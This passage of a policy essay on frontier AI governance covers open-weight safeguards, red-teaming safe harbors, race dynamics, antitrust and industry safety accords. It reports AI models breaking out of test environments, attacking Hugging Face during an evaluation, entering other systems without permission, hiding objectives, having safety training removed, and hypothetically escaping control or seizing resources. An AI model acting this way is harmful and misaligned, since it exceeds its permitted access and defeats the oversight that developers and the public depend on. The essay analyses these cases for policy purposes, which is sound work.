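But trade would not remove the danger. With these payoffs, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Peace would require each side to trust the other, and humans can't yet check what an AI system intends.

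Another objection is that an AGI with property could grow rich and use its wealth to push humans aside. Salib and Goldstein take this seriously but think trade would remain worthwhile for a long time. Even an AGI that was better than people at everything would gain by leaving some tasks to them and using its time for more valuable work. That is true, but the AGI might gain still more by seizing the land and electricity that people use. Courts could not stop it if it had become more powerful than the government that enforces their rulings.

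It is also unclear who the legal person would be. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a few models. If one copy broke a contract, a court would have to decide whether to fine that copy, every copy, or the next model trained from them. A developer might also use an AGI with little money as a shell company, leaving it with the debts and keeping the profits.

For now, it is much easier to penalize a developer than its AI. No human intended the attack on Hugging Face, but California could still sue OpenAI over it. Salib and Goldstein's proposal matters more for an AGI that has permanently escaped its developer's control, or whose developer no longer exists. Any law that lets an AGI own property should therefore keep the AGI's developer, if it still exists, liable for whatever the AGI cannot pay.

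## Keeping research and open-weight models possible

A rule written for a company with $90 billion in revenue can also apply to a university laboratory that has no lawyers. Researchers need laws that exempt small projects, protect people who test other companies' models in good faith, and stay stable long enough for researchers to finish their work. Many also need computing power they can't afford.

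### Room for small developers and universities

Compute thresholds already exempt almost all academic training. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 70 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million at $2 an hour, which hardly any university could afford. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also explicitly exempted accredited universities doing academic research.

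The EU AI Act has lower thresholds and relies more on exemptions. It doesn't apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research on any model before it reaches the market. But a university may lose the scientific research exemption if it licenses its model to a start-up, and the pre-market exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

An exemption based on purpose can also cover too much. At least one of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and the attack began during a test, so a broad research exemption might have covered it. Size is a safer basis if the law measures it sensibly.

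The FRONTIER Act doesn't quite do that, because a laboratory that adapted a published frontier model could count as a frontier developer even if it added only a ten-thousandth of the original compute. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Congress should copy that rule. Small modifications can still be dangerous, but requiring a transparency report from every graduate student who modifies a model would not help much.

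### Protecting people who test models

An outside researcher who tries to jailbreak a commercial model usually breaks the company's terms of use. The company can close the researcher's account and might sue under computer crime or copyright law. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't bind private companies, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone who gets a model to give advice on biological viruses.

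In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended safe harbors for outside evaluators, but California left them out of SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given immunity to licensed verifiers. That immunity would not have covered a professor without a license.

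Criminals may call themselves researchers to get legal protection. A law could protect only testers who identify themselves to the developer, avoid other people's data, promptly report what they find, and withhold details that would help an attacker. Few criminals would accept those conditions. The developer could still suspend an account that seemed dangerous, but would have to review the decision within a few days.

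### Computing power and access to models

SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. But the law only requires a group of experts to produce a plan by January 2027, and even that depends on funding from the legislature.

The Great American AI Act draft would have made the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a pilot since 2024, permanent in law. The resource would have offered data, training and computing power to researchers, public bodies and small companies. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no budget for it. In 2023 a federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so even with that funding, the public resource would have at most about an eighth of one such company's AI budget.

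Public computing also doesn't give researchers access to the leading closed models. For the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Researchers who study hidden loyalties may therefore need much more access than an ordinary customer gets.

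The June draft did include two forms of access. It would have required large developers to let maintainers of critical open-source software use their models for security work. A testbed program would also have brought together national laboratories, universities and companies to evaluate AI systems. Users would have had to reimburse the laboratories unless the Commerce Secretary waived the charge. Congress should waive this charge for universities and require developers to give a few approved teams access to weights at a secure site.

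### Rules that stay put

The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that supporters of the draft argued a single national standard would help innovation. The timing of rules matters as much as their uniformity, because companies plan training runs many months ahead. The European Commission published its guidelines for general-purpose models on July 18, 2025, about two weeks before the duties began.

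The law will need updates, but these make it less predictable for developers. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace the measure a threshold is based on if it stops working. Such a change could bring a developer under the law halfway through a project. A regulator could publish each change six months in advance and exempt training runs already under way, unless a model poses an urgent danger.

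### Why safeguards fail once weights are public

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own machines. Researchers value this because they can examine the model's internal workings and repeat one another's experiments on the same version. A hospital can use one without sending patient records to another company. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed a letter defending open weights, according to *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026). They asked for targeted measures against real risks instead of sweeping restrictions.

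Most safeguards against misuse depend on the model running on the developer's servers. When someone runs a downloaded copy, the developer can't see the prompts, so it can't detect an attack or identify the attacker, and it has no account to close. The filters that check a hosted model's answers are separate programs, which the user can leave out.

Refusals are part of the model itself, but users can train them away. Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had undone the safety training of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities.

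A developer also cannot recall the model. An emergency order could require the developer to take down its download page and stop large hosting companies from offering copies, which would inconvenience casual users. But people who already had the file could keep using and sharing it.

Laws written for hosted models can therefore make little sense for open ones. Slater points out that many proposals assume one company controls a product's distribution and everything that happens afterward. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), counts a model's "evading control" of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk. The developer of a downloaded model no longer controls it, so the model can't evade the developer's control. If the user deliberately lets the model act freely, it may not be evading the user's control either, even if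 nobody can stop it.

Slater reports that open-source developers in California persuaded legislators to change several bills while keeping the bills' safety aims. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they protect *unreleased* weights from theft, so publishing the weights doesn't itself count as a security failure. The EU exempts open-source developers from some documentation requirements unless their models pose systemic risk.

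### What a developer can do before release

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, which seems to work fairly well for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models still lacked most of that knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. But they could use dangerous information if a user pasted it into the prompt, and someone with more data and computing power might restore the missing knowledge.

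Hacking ability is harder to filter out. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so filtering removed only about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point gain.

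The likely reason is that hacking draws on general skill at reading and writing code, which customers want. The scores also don't show how easily someone could teach the missing material back to the model. Anyone has been able to try since the weights became public on November 4. Filtering is still worth doing, but legal compliance should depend on what the filtered model can do, not just on whether it was filtered.

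Developers can also test the model that an attacker would make from theirs. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version was still weaker than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered. A regulator should require a test like this before a developer publishes the weights of any frontier model, because testing only the unaltered model is a poor way to predict what people will do with it.

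Finally, a developer can offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot waited 12 days between the two. California and the June federal draft let a developer publish its transparency report at the same time as the weights, which is too late for anyone to act on it. US merger law usually makes companies notify the government and wait 30 days before a large merger. A similar wait for frontier weights would give outside testers time to find serious problems while the developer could still fix them.

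### Whether the SAFE AI draft would end open-weight release

Critics say the SAFE AI draft would end open-weight release in the United States. Hashim and colleagues write that the draft would have government evaluators test models before external deployment and require the models to meet federal safety standards. If those standards required a developer to monitor users or be able to withdraw the model, no open-weight model could meet them. Liability for a model's unintended actions could have a similar effect, since a company might not want to be responsible for thousands of copies it cannot supervise.

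However, none of the provisions Hashim and colleagues describe forbids publishing weights. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but a model well behind the frontier should not seem that dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the emergency power "targeted" and says it is reserved for serious and immediate danger. The sponsors could also reply that officials need to check open models before release because no order will work afterward.

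The charge is too strong as a description of the draft, but it is a reasonable warning about the standards regulators would write, because officials would have good reason to be stricter with a release they could never reverse. The bill should state that losing control of copies is not by itself a violation, and that regulators must assess the harm people could do with an altered model. With those changes, the bill would probably stop only the most capable open models, at least until defenses improved.

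The AI Kill Switch Act may be a bigger threat to open weights, because a developer can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Its sponsors should limit the shutdown duty to copies the developer runs and deal with the publication of weights separately.

An outright ban on publishing open weights would be hard to enforce. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether the government could implement one at all, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights. An American ban would leave their models on the internet and give American researchers fewer alternatives to them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if they apply at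 the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, because a government can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than a download.

The Manhattan Institute wants a legal safe harbor for open weights. This could be fair if developers had to earn it. A developer that filtered its data, passed a test on a maliciously altered version of its model and completed the waiting period could be protected from lawsuits over what other people later did with modified copies. It should lose that protection if it hid a dangerous result.

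### What compliance costs

Public estimates of compliance costs are rough. In *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute used several language models to estimate how much work New York's RAISE bill would create. The first-year estimates ranged from about 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or roughly $214,000 to $562,000 at $200 an hour. These are guesses about an earlier version of the bill, and different prompts might have produced different numbers.

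SB 53 requires similar documents, so its paperwork probably costs a similar amount. Even the highest figure would be about 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer just above California's threshold for a large developer.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000. This figure comes from listing the necessary tasks and multiplying the hours they take by typical wages. But it covers products such as hiring software. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later, so the estimate is almost no use for judging what a frontier developer pays.

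Neither estimate includes the cost of waiting. For the company in the earlier example, with $5 billion in annual revenue, releasing a model 30 days early was worth about $40 million, about 70 times the highest estimate for the RAISE paperwork. The length of the paperwork is therefore a poor guide to a law's cost. A two-page license application could cost far more than a 200-page framework if the regulator took six months to answer it.

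### Whether the rules protect large companies

Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that big US laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. A law that made open models harder to publish would help those laboratories whether or not it made anyone safer.

The July dispute over the open-weight letter added to the suspicion. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not. Masnick argues that Anthropic opposes a ban in name while supporting restrictions that would remove what makes open-weight models useful.

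The tiers in the transparency laws mostly resolve the objection. A start-up that trains its own models below 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, and Ball limits his draft's transparency rules to the largest developers for the same reason. If the federal bill's framework and audit cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.75 percent of spending for the start-up from the earlier table, which spent $2 billion over three years, and 0.025 percent for the giant, which spends $20 billion a year. The start-up's relative burden would be 30 times heavier, but still too small to decide which company wins.

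The objection is stronger against other rules. Under a licensing rule, established companies can keep selling their existing models while they wait for a license, but a new company may have nothing to sell. A new developer with no safety record would also find compulsory insurance harder to get. And a requirement to control a model after release would exclude open-weight developers, however well funded, even though they put the most pressure on the big companies' prices.

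A regulator could reduce these effects by deciding on licenses within a fixed time and helping new companies pay for their first evaluation. It should also check whether each duty prevents harm or merely assumes a particular business model. Large companies may support a rule for selfish reasons and still be right about the danger, so the regulator should judge the rule as if a small company had proposed it.

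### Safety research that needs dangerous abilities

Most safety research doesn't require a dangerous model. Researchers can study how networks store information, improve the statistical methods used in testing, or look for ways to make models more honest, using small models that could not help anyone build a weapon. Legislators have no reason to require approval for this work, even when its results reflect badly on a developer.

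Some important studies need models with dangerous abilities. The Hong trial and AISI's Zero Energy tests, for example, both used models without their usual safeguards. To find out how well a developer's filtering works, someone also has to try to restore the knowledge it removed. If the law banned all work with unsafe models, developers could release them without anyone outside the developer having measured the danger.

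But safety research can cause accidents. The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation of hacking ability, so calling an experiment safety research should not exempt it from containment rules. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one, and a regulator could require similar substitutes wherever researchers could use them to answer the same question. If no substitute would work, researchers could use an isolated facility, with a second team that watches the experiment and can stop it.

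The law should base these requirements on what a model can do and which systems it can reach. A study of deception in a weak model on an isolated computer would need no special permission, but a test of a frontier hacking model would, whether a university or an AI company runs it. The regulator could approve a laboratory once for a whole class of dangerous tests instead of reviewing each one. Researchers could then test a new model within days of its release, while the results could still affect how people use it.

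## Cooperation between AI companies

A regulator can check one company at a time, but much of the pressure on a company to take risks comes from its competitors. Two developers may both want six more months of testing and still release early, because whichever waited would lose customers to the other.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine this reasoning, mainly as it applies to countries. The usual version is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between humans and an AGI, with a payoff of 3 for each side if neither races and 4 for a side that races alone. They object that racing also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt the winner too. If that risk reduced the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, a company that expected its rival to wait would do better to wait as well. The companies would then mainly need a reason to trust each other to wait.

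### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competing teams would give up. In its model, each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

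A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose enmity is 1, and two teams both know that the leader's capability is 1.5 and the rival's is 1.1. If the leader takes every precaution, it scores 0.5. The rival can beat that by lowering its safety to just under 0.6, so the leader has to cut its safety too. This continues until the leader's safety is 0.4 and its score is 1.1, which the rival can't beat even with no precautions. The leader then wins with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

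In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of only 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. The rival could still win by cutting its own safety below 0.4, but it would gain no more than by letting the safer leader win.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger over all possible capabilities, depending on what the teams know. For *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

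| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know its position might be about to win anyway, so cutting safety could spoil its success. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose and takes more risks. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. Knowing all the capabilities is sometimes safer than each team knowing only its own, if enmity is low and capability matters little, but knowing none is always at least as safe as either.

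These percentages are not forecasts, because the model describes a single race with no customers or regulators. Real companies release AI systems every few months and can learn from smaller failures. The model also assumes that teams cannot make binding agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race.

### Which kinds of openness add to the danger

The result is an argument against companies sharing their progress with one another, such as the test scores of unreleased models or the dates of their next training runs. A company that learns its rival is a month behind has a reason to skip a test. Secrecy would achieve little for released models, because competitors can buy access and test the models themselves.

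The model is not an argument against sharing safety methods, because it assumes that a given amount of safety always slows a team by the same amount. A better filter for dangerous answers would let a team be equally safe while losing less speed, so a company that gave its filter to competitors would make it easier for them to be careful.

Incident reports are mostly in the same category, since they warn other companies about flaws their own models may have. But they can also reveal a company's progress. When OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, its competitors learned how good its unreleased models were at hacking. A company could tell its competitors how a safeguard failed and give the details of the model's abilities only to a regulator. California's confidential summaries of internal models already work somewhat like this.

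### What companies can do together

Sharing information about threats is the easiest kind of cooperation. If one company closes an account because the user was trying to make a virus, the user can open another with a competitor. The competitor is more likely to notice the user's attempts if the first company has told it which prompts and patterns of use to look for. Companies should be more cautious about exchanging customers' names, because a mistaken suspicion could shut an innocent researcher out of every leading model.

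AI companies can cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

Sharing incidents promptly can prevent repeats, as it does in aviation, and AI companies have already had failures that resemble one another. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models in test environments entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

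Common test standards would make companies' results comparable and stop each company from choosing the test its model is most likely to pass. But every company could then miss the same danger, or train its models to do well on the shared test. Companies should therefore keep running their own tests, and an outside body should keep some of the shared questions secret.

Companies can also check one another's models. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. A competitor has the expertise to find faults and, unlike an auditor the company hires, has no reason to be lenient. But it may have a reason to exaggerate the faults it finds, so both companies should publish enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

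In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went much further, promising to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. In the race model, this would leave one fewer team competing, which is also why Armstrong and colleagues favor mergers. But a merger of leading developers would also concentrate power in fewer hands, which is a serious drawback if one of the main dangers is that a few people could misuse AGI.

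The most demanding form of cooperation is an agreement on when to pause. For example, companies could agree that if any company's model escapes containment, all of them will stop training more capable models for 30 days while they check for the same flaw. Each company would lose less than if it paused alone, because its competitors could not use the time to get ahead.

Under this rule, a company that reported an escape would stop its own work along with everyone else's, so it might prefer to say nothing. An independent verifier with access to the companies' logs should therefore decide whether the condition has been met. The agreement would also need an end date and a rule for what happens if a company outside it takes the lead.

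Scientists have voluntarily paused research before. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, and researchers generally complied until scientists agreed on precautions at a conference the next year. But the biologists had much less money at stake than AI companies do, and many relied on government grants that they could have lost by ignoring the request.

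### Where competition law stands in the way

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits for competition against its harms. But they usually condemn outright agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering the companies' justifications.

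If two developers discover a jailbreak that works on both of their models, they can exchange details of how to block it with little antitrust risk, because their customers get safer products and each company remains free to compete. If they agree that neither will release a new model before June, a court could treat this much like an agreement to limit output, because it keeps products off the market.

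Two AI companies could agree that neither will release a model until it passes a shared biology test. This would restrict competition less than agreeing to wait until a fixed date, because each company could release its model as soon as it passed. But a court would still ask whether the test measured a real danger and whether the companies had chosen a pass mark that smaller competitors could not reach.

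A safety motive does not by itself make an agreement between competitors legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Cooperation on safety can make products safer, but companies can also use it as a cover for delaying improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research program to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case.

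A company may legally slow development on its own, even if a competitor independently does the same, but proving that the decisions were independent is difficult. Loupia (2026, *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*) reports that after OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they wanted to slow development, US antitrust specialists worried that the announcements could amount to an illegal agreement. Executives who discuss a slowdown in public may seem to be proposing an agreement to their competitors.

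Within days, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so if a delay cost 10 million subscribers $5 each, the companies could owe $150 million.

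### Exemption or guidance

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the exemption would protect the companies from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

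AI companies' requests for more safety regulation and for antitrust exemptions are compatible, because a law can take years and an agreement between companies could reduce the danger in the meantime. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has doubted that companies making both requests are sincere (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). A better objection is that a broad exemption would let the largest companies decide how fast everyone's products improve, without anyone representing customers or smaller competitors.

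Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a special exemption, but many would welcome official guidance. One warns that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. In the 1980s, for instance, makers of steel conduit packed a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. AI companies could do something similar by writing a safety standard that no open-weight model could meet.

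The Justice Department could give guidance through a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan that companies have described. The FTC can issue advisory opinions. One of the Chamber's experts stresses that the agencies would have to answer promptly. In 2020 they promised to answer requests about pandemic cooperation within seven days.

But a letter from the Justice Department does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the subscribers' lawsuit. This is the strongest reason for Congress to act too. It has already passed narrower protections that it could copy, such as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Schiff's July bill resembles. Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and standard-setting. Companies that notify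 the government of a joint project also owe only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose a lawsuit over it.

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This is probably true of threat reports and shared tests. An agreement to delay products is much harder to fit within existing law, because the protections for joint research do not cover agreements on when to sell.

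Congress could cover that case with a narrow exemption that protects a pause only if an independent verifier confirms a specified safety problem, the companies notify the FTC, and the pause ends within a month or two unless the government approves an extension. Companies would lose the protection if they discussed prices or customers. Smaller competitors should be able to join the pause on the same terms.

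Competition law is much less of an obstacle if the government requires the delay. Companies can lobby together for such a rule, because antitrust law does not prohibit joint petitions to government. Once the rule is in force, each company can comply without making an agreement with its competitors.

### The proposed safety pact

On September 4, 2026, the lawmakers behind the three state frontier laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on AI companies to jointly negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing framework, which third parties would verify. They were responding to the Hugging Face attack, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They want the companies to act before governments do because they expect AI to advance faster than governments can currently respond, but they do not consider the pact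 a replacement for legislation.

Independent verification could help with the information problem in the race model. A verifier could tell every member whether the others were keeping to the agreed pace without revealing who was ahead. The verifier would need strong security, since its files would contain the information that competitors should not have.

The lawmakers' support would not protect the companies from a federal antitrust suit. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known about and tolerated it. States can shield private agreements from federal antitrust law, but only by adopting a clear policy of restricting competition and actively supervising the results. If Wiener and his colleagues want companies to negotiate a pact soon, they should consider writing that supervision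 into state law.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also called for common standards. Companies would find it easier to agree on such standards than on a pace of development, because they could improve their tests without delaying releases.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a much looser agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch, but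 neither company signed.

Mascellino lists four layers of checks that the companies accepted. First, each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and try to prevent models from entering other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team will check that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor will assess them. Fourth, a committee of independent directors will receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

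The accord originally had no timetable. The White House announced one on December 3 after meeting with the companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
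| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

A company that misses these deadlines faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Without legal powers, such a committee could do no more than embarrass a company.

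Other laws might still apply if a company lied about its compliance. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, investors can sue over false statements that affect a share price, and SB 53 bans some misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that admitted it had hired no auditor would face much less legal risk under these laws.

Unlike the lawmakers' proposal, the accord contains no agreement on pace. It might still be a useful start, since regular meetings could produce the common tests that a later pacing agreement would need. Trump's signature alone gives the companies no antitrust protection, so they should get antitrust guidance for those meetings. Ferguson is well placed to arrange it because he is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord.

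### How far companies kept earlier promises

AI companies had made promises to a president before the accord. In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on testing, security and disclosure, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House (2024).

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises. The average was slightly more than half of the available points, though OpenAI scored 83 percent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Some companies may have had good security that they did not want to describe, so these scores may partly reflect secrecy. But competitors have little reason to trust a promise that nobody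 outside the company can check.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one. Many of the frameworks were thin, as their low scores in the study by Stelling and colleagues show, but most of the best-known developers did publish one.

Companies have more trouble keeping promises that require them to give up computing power or time. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke this promise. OpenAI could have argued that it still had time to keep it, but that became harder to believe after it disbanded the team in 2024.

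Based on this record, most of the six companies will probably form a team and hire an auditor by December 31, since neither costs much and anyone can see whether they have done it. There is much less reason to expect a company to hold back a profitable model when its auditor objects. That decision will often depend on whether competitors would have to wait too, and the accord does not ensure that they would.

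## Cooperation between states

All six companies that signed the White House accord are American, so a developer in China or France could keep racing even if the six kept every promise. National laws have the same limit. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and every American developer obeyed it, a criminal in Ohio could still download an open-weight model from a foreign laboratory and run it on chips rented in a third country. If someone abroad used that model to start an epidemic, the disease could also reach Ohio. The World Internet Conference, an organization based in Beijing, argues in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that one country's rules cannot easily constrain AI, yet no country can avoid its effects.

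How much a country loses by acting alone depends on the rule. If the leading country paused alone, it would lose its lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only China joined the pause, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly puts the American lead at around seven months.

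Safeguards against misuse slow developers much less, so a country can adopt them alone without giving up much. It mainly needs other countries' help to stop attackers from switching to a less careful supplier.

### Whether a state should race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the view that a powerful state should build AGI before its rivals do. Its supporters expect whoever controls AGI first to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate every other country. They also point out that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI development might also slow safety research.

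Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI makes many different disasters more likely. An AGI with the wrong goals might seize power, or its owner might use it to do so. A country that feared domination might attack its rival before the rival finished building AGI. Rapid change could overwhelm one institution after another, or people could gradually hand over control to AI even if no AI disobeyed them. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one does not rule out the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of a race could dominate the losers.

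*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how AI could increase the danger of war. Governments can count a rival's missiles but can't easily measure its AI, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A state might also fear that its rival's AI would soon find its submarines and destroy its ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, but the fear alone might make a government quick to attack.

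A cautious state may lose to a reckless one. In the earlier example with two companies, waiting together was worth 3 to each and racing alone was worth 2.5. Suppose these payoffs also apply to two states, each gets 1 if both race, and a state that waits while its rival races gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, it expects 3(1 − *p*) from waiting and 2.5(1 − *p*) + *p* from racing. Waiting is better only if *p* is below one-third.

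If the cautious state learned of its rival's project soon enough to catch up, it would get 1 instead of 0, and waiting would be better at any probability below 1. These payoffs are invented, but they show why the dispute depends so much on verification, since a state doesn't have to trust its rival if it can detect cheating in time to respond.

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Chinese officials could also doubt the intentions of the United States, where a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024 and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Each government can justify its own haste by calling the other reckless.

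### From warnings to a halt

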